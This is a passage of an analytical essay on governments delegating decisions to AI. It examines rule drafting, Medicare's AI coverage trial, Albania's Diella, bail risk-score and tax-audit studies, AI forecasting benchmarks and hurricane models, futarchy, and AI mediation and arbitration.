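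Formally, the list was advice, the lowest degree of delegation. But an official who wants to keep a "munchable" contract must defend it, while nobody has to defend the contracts that the model passed over. When officials have little time, the model's label comes close to being the default decision.

Drafting rules belongs at the second degree. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough". An error in a regulation does more damage than an error in one benefit ruling because it affects everyone the regulation covers.

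American agencies, however, face unusually strong scrutiny when they make rules. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain its choices, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. These safeguards work as long as the explanation reflects what officials actually considered. If a language model also drafts the replies to the comments and the justification for the court, judges might be reviewing reasons that played no part in anyone's decision.

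One system can operate at two degrees at once. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to check whether certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations, meet its coverage rules. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Approvals have no such requirement, so software could make them alone, at the fourth degree, while refusals stay at the second. This division is sensible because a mistaken refusal may leave a patient in pain, while a mistaken approval costs the programme money. But the protection for patients depends on how carefully the clinician reads the file, and Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which could encourage refusals.

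### Why governments delegate, and who gains control

Money and staff shortages explain most of the American cases. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, when it turned to Gemini for drafting. A staff shortage is an awkward reason to delegate this work, since the people who leave could have checked the drafts. Expected savings can also fail to appear, as when Australia's automated Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts that the government later had to refund.

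Backlogs are a better reason to use AI. To join the European Union, Albania must align its laws with thousands of European measures. Rama said in 2023 that the country had dealt with only 500 out of 3,484 in ten years, according to Verfassungsblog. AI can translate these texts and flag conflicts with Albanian law. No one's claim or contract depends directly on the first draft, and lawyers can check it against the original.

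Fighting corruption is the most attractive reason to give decisions to AI, and the one whose strength depends most on the type of decision. If a portal issues a birth certificate to everyone entitled to one, no clerk can demand a bribe for it. In procurement, somebody still has to decide what to buy and how much weight to give to price or quality. Those choices can favour one bidder before any bid arrives, and even an impartial evaluator would then apply them. Rama wants Diella to help with the specifications too, but whoever configures Diella could then favour a bidder in the same way.

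For now that is AKSHI, which reports to the prime minister. Rama has called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father", and the opposition fears roughly that kind of loyalty. Nicole Anliker reported in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that he also announced Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, chatbots that would take notes for members of parliament and advise them. Legislators are supposed to question the government about systems like Diella, and they would do so with advice from these assistants. Anliker also notes that the code is not public. The government says that Diella's work can be audited, but an audit would reassure outsiders only if someone independent of the prime minister carried it out. Alba Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, concludes that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needs.

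Centralising procurement gives the system that handles it more power. If every ministry buys through one body using one system, auditors have a single set of records to examine, and fixing an error helps every bidder at once. But anyone who gains improper control of that system also controls what every ministry buys.

Vendors also gain influence, although governments can limit it. The UAE wants at least 90% of its agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure, which would make it harder for a supplier to cut off access or see confidential files. But a ministry that hosts a company's model on its own servers does not know what the company trained it on, and may be unable to correct it without the company's help. Gulf News reports that Abu Dhabi is working with OpenAI to make its government rules readable by AI. A company that helps with this will also help decide what the vague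 terms in those rules mean.

Contracts give vendors a different kind of influence. In the Medicare trial, the government kept a good deal of control because it wrote the coverage rules and can penalise companies that refuse too much care. But it also gave the companies a financial interest in refusing care, and patients had no part in negotiating those terms.

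## Do algorithms decide individual cases better than officials do?

AI systems would be easier to defend, whoever controls them, if they decided cases more accurately than officials do. The best evidence comes from American courts, where judges have used risk scores for years. In the best-known simulation, an algorithm outperformed judges by a wide margin, but giving judges a score as advice has so far changed little.

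### The case against officials

The case for delegation starts with officials' inconsistency. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that a Colombian at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan add that even a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Some asylum judges, for instance, are more likely to refuse a claim if they granted the one before.

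Officials also use less information than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on AI in criminal courts and on the judges it is supposed to help. Judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, but they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In one experiment, a two-factor rule best described how three quarters of the participants decided.

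Software could apply such a rule the same way to everyone in seconds, while people now wait months for a hearing. An agency could also test the rule on thousands of old cases before using it on new ones, which nobody does with a new judge. But a rule applied consistently can repeat the same mistake in many cases, so the argument depends on how the decisions turn out.

### The New York bail study

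*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test, which used bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges in the city were supposed to consider little beyond whether the defendant would return to court. Bail is therefore mostly a matter of prediction, while sentencing also depends on what the offender deserves.

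The researchers had records of more than 750,000 defendants. They trained an algorithm on facts such as the current charge and past convictions, using a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then tested it on cases left out of the training data.

Comparing the algorithm's choices with the judges' was harder, because the records include outcomes only for people the judges released. Nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. He may not have behaved like a released defendant with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something missing from the file, such as a gang tattoo.

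The researchers got around much of this problem by relying on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Their caseloads are alike, so the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm "jail" the ten it ranks as riskiest. That leaves 80 people free, the same number as under the strict judge. Because the lenient judge released everyone in the algorithm's group, the researchers can count how many in each group missed court without having to guess.

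The algorithm did better than the strict judges. The additional people they jailed, compared with a lenient judge, came from across the whole range of risk rather than being the riskiest of those remaining. Judges tended to be too harsh on low-risk people facing a serious charge and too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor one.

Replacing judges entirely would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges jail. The researchers had to estimate how these people would behave if released, and they checked how the results changed if these people were riskier than their files indicated. In their main simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

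A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, even though it had no information that they lacked. Presumably it did better because it applied their usual reasoning without their lapses. This result is among the best evidence that inconsistency does real damage.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His estimates supported having an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occur. Whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of letting some offend.

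### What happened when judges saw a score

The scores that courts use are much cruder than Kleinberg's algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, adds up points for a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Researchers commonly test such tools by pairing a person who went on to offend or miss court with one who did not, and measuring how often the tool ranks the first as riskier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In studies, six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, scored between 64% and 73%.

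From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a pretrial risk score by randomly selecting half of bail hearings and giving the court official the score in those. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the score shifted decisions modestly. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released without paying bail when the official had the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

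Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the score sorted people poorly, since those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low ones. Second, bail itself seemed to make little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even a perfect score could hardly have helped.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked more closely at 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges who did not see the score's recommendation still made decisions that matched it in 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement to 75.5%. So if a court reported that its judges followed the score three times out of four, they would have made the same decision without it in most of those cases.

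Random assignment also let these researchers deal with the missing outcomes. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, if judges with the score had released fewer people who then stayed out of trouble, they must have demanded cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The researchers found no significant change in either kind of error. Following the score's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, with more needless cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also too harsh. But it had only a dozen facts about each person and is far weaker than 2026 models, so its results are poor evidence of what a current model could do.

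In a second trial, in four Utah counties, the judges were instead harsher than the score. They ruled from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 of these cases, in about two thirds of which the score recommended release. Judges set cash bail for about 80% of the people recommended for release when they could not see the recommendation, and for 72% when they could. Imai and colleagues find that whether this reduction is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless bail against new offences. They also object to risk scores in general, because a score estimates what a person will do if released, not whether bail would change it. Someone who will be rearrested either way gets a high score, even though cash bail would not prevent the rearrest.

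### Kentucky, and the judges who override

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the requirement took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reported. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The share of people released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of those spared bail would have paid it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

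One explanation is that judges in Kentucky have to win elections. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac argued in a report on Kentucky and Virginia that judges ignore advice to release people because they want to look tough on crime, according to the American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018). Voters may hear about it if a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score who then commits a crime, but they will never hear about a defendant who was jailed despite a low score.

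Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. After adopting the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, the county released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the assessment may not explain these results.

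Judges can have information that could justify overriding an algorithm, but most of those in one study did not use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared judges with the algorithm whose advice they were overriding, holding constant the share of defendants released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances that the algorithm did not take into account. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

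Overrides can also bring back the bias that a score was meant to remove. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice in ways that gave Black offenders longer sentences. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that New York City judges do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races. Judges may also consult a score for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and concluded that they used scores strategically to handle competing pressures from their institutions.

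Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An older analysis they cite pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States.

None of this refutes Kleinberg and colleagues, because they simulated a strong algorithm that makes the decision, while the trials tested a simple score that offers advice. The trials do refute the assumption that an agency can get the simulated gains just by giving officials a score. The agency would have to give the algorithm more authority or find officials who override it well, and whether human review can be made to work is a separate question. It would also have to choose a type of decision that affects what people do, and bail decisions in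 Dane County apparently did not.

### Tax audits

Tax authorities face a similar choice, since they can't audit everyone and must guess who has underpaid. They also know less about the people they don't audit. *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2025) used Italian records to simulate replacing the least promising tenth of audits with ones picked by an algorithm. This would have raised the amount of evasion detected by more than a third.

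*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of Senegal's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's choices were much worse. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits it selected, and those audits detected 89% less evasion.

The algorithm was simple and used limited data, and inspectors may have put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen. But the researchers calculated that even a machine-learning model would have raised the evasion detected only moderately. The inspectors seem to have known things about local businesses that weren't in any file. An algorithm is most likely to outperform officials where records are detailed and officials can learn little beyond them. A government needs to run a comparison like Senegal's to find out whether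 this is true of its own cases.

### What "better" leaves out

All of these comparisons use outcomes that an agency can measure, which may not match the law's purpose. Courts want to prevent crime, for example, but the data record arrests. Police make more arrests in districts they patrol heavily, so a model trained on arrests will rate people from those districts as riskier than they are. The model will still appear accurate, because its designers also test it against arrests.

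American tax audits show how much the choice of measure matters. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They then used data from random IRS audits, which show how much taxpayers in general underpay.

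If the IRS had targeted the largest underpayments, it would not have audited Black taxpayers more often. The disparity grows if the agency tries to avoid audits that find nothing, or concentrates on credits claimed in error rather than on all unpaid tax. Both are reasonable aims for a manager, and an algorithm that met them would look good on an internal report, but it would find many small mistakes by poor families and miss larger sums owed by people with complicated returns.

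The average error rate can also fall while the rate for one group rises. Suppose a new system cuts wrongful benefit refusals from 10% to 6% overall but doubles the rate for people who are paid irregularly. A cleaner on short contracts is now more likely to be wrongly refused than when a clerk read her form, and she can't tell this from the overall figure.

Errors in software also affect more people than one official's prejudice does. Every jurisdiction that uses the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring formula, so a badly chosen weight would mislead judges in dozens of places in the same direction. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state reviewed some 22,000 accusations that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

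### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

Defenders of algorithms reply that all these faults are easier to find and fix in software than in people. Mullainathan argued this in a 2019 essay for the New York Times, drawing on a study he had written with Ziad Obermeyer and others. American hospitals were choosing patients for extra care with software that used predicted cost as a measure of how sick they were. Black patients had received less treatment than white patients with the same illnesses and so had cost less, and the software ranked them too low. The researchers calculated that fixing this would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, most of the bias disappeared.

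This reply is strong because an auditor can run the same case through a program twice, changing only the defendant's race or address, which isn't possible with a judge. A single fix to a program also applies to everyone whose case it handles, as with the Dutch student grants software.

Some of the faults, however, reflect choices about fairness rather than bugs. If two groups are rearrested at different rates, no realistic score can ensure both that "high risk" means the same chance of rearrest in each group and that people who would not be rearrested are equally likely to get that label in each group. Engineers can build either version, but someone with the authority to choose between them has to do so and defend the choice to the people it disadvantages.

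Repairs also depend on someone seeing the errors. The IRS can audit a random sample of returns to learn what its algorithm missed, but a court would have to release some of the people it jails to learn whether they would have come back. Outsiders also need access, and the company behind COMPAS, another widely used risk score, has published little about how it works. Even with a willing court and a team from Harvard, getting an answer in Dane County took years. The county began testing its score in 2017, and the summary showing that the score had made no difference arrived in January 2024. An agency that buys language models would have replaced its system several times in that period.

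## Can governments rely on AI forecasts, and who answers for a wrong one?

Forecasts of public events are easier to check than risk scores for individuals, because everyone learns whether a hurricane came ashore, while a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. Governments that use them mostly treat them as one source of advice among several. Deciding how to act on a forecast is a separate problem, and greater accuracy helps with it less than one might hope.

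### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by June, and her colleague gives 60%. If the budget passes by then, she scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and her colleague scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, she does worse, with 0.64 against 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

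Under this formula, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is a worse 0.30.

The score on a single forecast means very little, since an event with an 80% chance doesn't happen one time in five. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, and comparing two forecasters is only straightforward if they answered the same ones.

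### How AI systems compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasters. Tetlock found in 2005 that political and economic experts predicted barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. ForecastBench uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which gives a Brier score of about 0.097.

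The top system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts, which another model combines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between this system and the superforecasters, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on questions generated from databases, where looking up past figures helps a lot. Cassi's system then ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

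Two problems weaken this result. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer new ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute admits is becoming less reliable. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the mark by chance. That point is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in making it.

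ForecastBench also shows entrants the current market price on its market questions. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A government that can look up a good market price therefore gains little by also asking an AI system. But prediction markets cover few of the questions a ministry cares about, and a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

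The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. They combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The combined forecast scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals (95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

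*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the humans' lead over the bots had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer tournament, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual people kept more of an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans. There is good evidence that they equal them, but still little that they beat them.

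ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid leaked answers, a common flaw in claims about AI forecasting, by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A developer who tests a model on last year's events has to make sure that neither its training data nor its web searches contain the outcomes. This is difficult, partly because faulty dates in Google's index can let later articles into the search results, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses.

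### Governments that already use AI forecasts

Weather services have gone furthest in using AI forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in live forecasting in 2025. These models learn from decades of past weather how conditions tend to develop, and run much faster than traditional models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the centre's 240 Atlantic forecasts from the 2025 season with the storms' actual positions. The official forecasts were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead and 162 at five days. They were more accurate than nearly every model, but Google DeepMind's was slightly more accurate up to three days ahead. DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts in 2026, as of 6 September, according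 to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

People still issue the official forecast at the National Hurricane Center. Wallace Hogsett, its science operations officer, defends this in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). He claims the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the 2025 figures for short-range Atlantic tracks don't support this. His better argument is that AI models and physics models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters who understand both can judge how uncertain a forecast is. For example, the AI models settled on the likely track and strength of Hurricane Melissa early, but traditional models did better in other cases. The official forecasts of 2025 were also better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen.

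In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes the forecasts as accurate, though the university was a partner in the project. In surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*. If a wrong forecast leads a farmer to sow too early, the farmer may lose the crop, and the ministry bears none of that loss.

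Central banks are more cautious. Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model in preparing its interest rate decisions, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). The model uses about 60 indicators to predict a range for future inflation. The ECB found that its own projections were more accurate when they lay near the middle of that range, so a projection near the edge serves as a warning. The model is one input among many, which makes it hard to trace a particular rate decision to it. In a 2026 benchmark of 31 central banks, most economics departments reported using machine learning alongside traditional models, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*.

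Intelligence agencies disclose much less. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that American analysts would make better judgements if they combined forecasting methods with their existing techniques, which suggests that analysts don't yet do this routinely. Just Security has called AI systems that accurately predict geopolitical shifts by themselves "largely aspirational".

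### Why an accurate forecast does not settle a policy

An AI system can accurately forecast what will happen after each choice a government might make without showing what the choice itself changes. Suppose a governor asks how many people will die in the next hurricane if she orders an evacuation, and how many if she doesn't. The system accurately predicts twelve deaths with an evacuation and three without one. This doesn't mean that evacuating causes nine more deaths, because governors order evacuations for strong storms and not for weak ones. A weak storm, for which nobody evacuates, might kill three people. A strong storm might kill twenty without an evacuation and twelve with one, so evacuating for a strong storm would save eight lives.

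Alexander makes the same point about elections. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the new government. AI systems might help by forecasting every combination of relevant circumstances and comparing combinations that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. The method still fails if the list of circumstances omits something important.

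AI systems may also be worse at this kind of question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which governments can't do with a real evacuation.

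A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If people flee after a warning, fewer of them die and the predicted death toll looks too high. If the ECB raises interest rates because a model predicted inflation, and inflation then stays low, the prediction looks like a false alarm even though it may have been right. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. If a monsoon forecast sent by text message leads millions of farmers to plant the same crop, the price of that crop may fall. Harford worries about this influence because some of the world's most powerful companies control the forecasting systems.

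Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score because there are so few events to check them against. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) lists scarce data as a main obstacle to predicting geopolitical events, which are relatively rare and can have random triggers. If one system puts the yearly chance of a particular war at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, their average Brier scores will differ by only about 0.0001 after thirty peaceful years. Thirty peaceful years are likely under either forecast, with a 74% chance even if the yearly risk is 1%. A government deciding how much to spend on shelters therefore can't determine from the systems' records which one is right.

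Even with a perfectly accurate probability, a government still has to decide what it is trying to achieve. An evacuation that costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the storm hits is worth ordering whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 10/200, or 5%. But somebody had to choose the value of human lives included in the $200 million, and decide whether the cost should include the wages that hourly workers lose when their workplaces close. Two governors who make these choices differently can accept the same forecast and make opposite decisions without either being wrong about the facts.

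### Futarchy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 2000 that governments separate these two tasks completely. He called the system futarchy and summed it up as "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and anyone could bet on how a proposed law would affect it. One market would price future welfare assuming the law passes, and a second assuming it fails. Bettors in the market whose condition didn't come about would get their money back. The law would pass if the prices clearly showed higher welfare with it than without it.

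The main objection is that these prices are conditional forecasts, so they have the same flaw as the governor's figures of twelve and three. Suppose traders expect a bank rescue law to pass only if the banks turn out to be in serious trouble. They will then predict low welfare if it passes, so the prices will count against the law even if the rescue would help.

Defenders reply that the bias disappears if the market price determines the decision immediately, because no later news can then affect both the decision and the economy. This works only if traders already know everything that might influence the decision. Deciding a small share of proposals by lottery, and paying out only on bets about those proposals, is more reliable. But a government would then have to enact some laws that traders expected to do harm.

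AI forecasters could replace the bettors. As Alexander notes, conditional markets attract few customers and have to refund people, while anyone can ask an AI system a conditional question. But the software has no money to lose, so it faces no penalty for error. Neither arrangement provides accountability in Bovens's sense, since even a trader who loses money on a bad bet doesn't have to explain anything to the public. The representatives would still answer for the welfare measure. They would also have to answer for whatever it left out, because market prices would not reflect it.

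### Who answers for a wrong forecast?

The National Hurricane Center's annual report is a better record of judgement than most officials leave. The centre scores its original forecast even if it later issued an emergency update. It also compares its errors with those of a simple formula that uses no information about the current atmosphere, so that an easy season doesn't make the forecasters look good. The report for 2025 discloses that the official Atlantic forecasts tended to place storms too far to the northeast. By contrast, a minister who promises that a reform will "boost growth" gives no number or date to check. Publishing a record doesn't by itself hold anyone accountable, but it gives a legislative committee specific results to ask about.

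Officials can also use a forecast's probability to avoid blame. Suppose an AI system gives a 20% chance of a flood, the mayor does nothing and the town floods. The mayor can correctly say that the system rated a flood unlikely, and the vendor can correctly say that events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, without either taking responsibility for the damage.

An inquiry can avoid this trap by judging the vendor on hundreds of forecasts and the mayor on what he did when he heard "20%". If the town's costs were like those in the hurricane example, he should have ordered an evacuation at any forecast above 5%, so he is at fault even if the forecast was good. He would find this hard to dispute if the town had published its threshold before the flood.

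The vendor's record also has to come from the system the town is using. Between January and July 2026, Cassi AI refined how its system gathers and organises information, and a company that enters several versions in a tournament can advertise whichever one did best. A buyer should ask for the scores of the exact version on sale, on questions like the ones the buyer needs answered.

Systems that share models and sources can also make the same mistakes. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used OpenAI's GPT-5 and a news service called AskNews, which many of Metaculus's own bots also used. The maker of the best open-source bot included the model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts. Simply adding more bots doesn't help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, much worse than the top ten.

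Human and AI forecasters can make the same mistakes. According to Alexander, the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. One miss is weak evidence of a shared mistake, but misses in the same direction every year suggest one. Consulting human forecasters alongside AI would not have corrected it, since they made it too.

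A finance ministry, a central bank and a budget watchdog are supposed to check one another. If all three consult the same model, their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right. In a survey reported in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, central bankers' main concern about AI was a related one, that behaviour driven by it could "accelerate future crises". The hurricane centre protects itself by running its physics models alongside the AI ones. Similarly, other agencies could have some staff make their own forecasts before they see the system's.

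That practice would have another benefit. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires, and cites research by Tetlock and others in which forecasting tournaments reduced participants' political polarisation. An official who has worked out how a flood could happen can also answer a committee's questions about it, which is difficult for someone who has only read that the chance was 20%.

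## Can AI settle disputes, and what happens when it is used in war?

Besides making forecasts that inform people's decisions, AI systems now help to settle disputes, where at least one side is likely to be unhappy with the result. It then matters whether that side can demand reasons for the decision, an appeal, or a person who has to answer for it. People in mediation can do without these because they can refuse to settle. A company that agrees to arbitration knowingly gives up most of its right to appeal, but the families of people who die in an air strike haven't agreed to give up anything.

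### Mediation

A mediator helps two parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether a language model does this better than an untrained person. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a customer who had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The two sides could bargain over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted of each other. Before negotiating, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most. Some sellers negotiated without a mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had GPT-5. The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, and both could see each side's priorities.

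Another language model rated the emotion in the sellers' messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages, a statistically significant drop. There was no significant drop with the human mediators. But the AI mediator's effect was small, and the ratings were rough. The model's scores for anger agreed moderately with those of human raters, and its scores for fear did not agree with them at all.

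It is less clear that the disputes ended better. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more the AI seemed to add to the total value of the outcome compared with a human, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). If the type of mediator made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in eighteen. Negotiations collapsed in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance in groups of 50 to 59.

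GPT-4o always played the customer, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can calm two angry people. It also didn't include professional mediators, who might have done much better than novices earning a few dollars.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes an earlier system, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which was designed for groups who disagree about politics. Each member of a group wrote an opinion. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the software picked the winner of this simulated vote. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.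 A follow-up with a virtual citizens' assembly, chosen to resemble the British population, had similar results. However, participants only had to endorse a statement and did not have to give up money, as the seller in the jersey dispute did.

Parties to a mediation can reject any proposal, so they have little need for an appeal. But they need to know who runs an AI mediator, because a system with access to both sides' priorities can steer them towards a deal that favours one side, and the other may never notice. An online marketplace that earns its fees from sellers, for example, would have a reason to favour them.

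### How the AI arbitrator works

An arbitrator decides a dispute, and courts will enforce the decision. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration in the United States, made an AI arbitrator available in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It takes two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents, without live witnesses. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, it trained the arbitrator on its own past construction awards and intends to extend it to other types of case.

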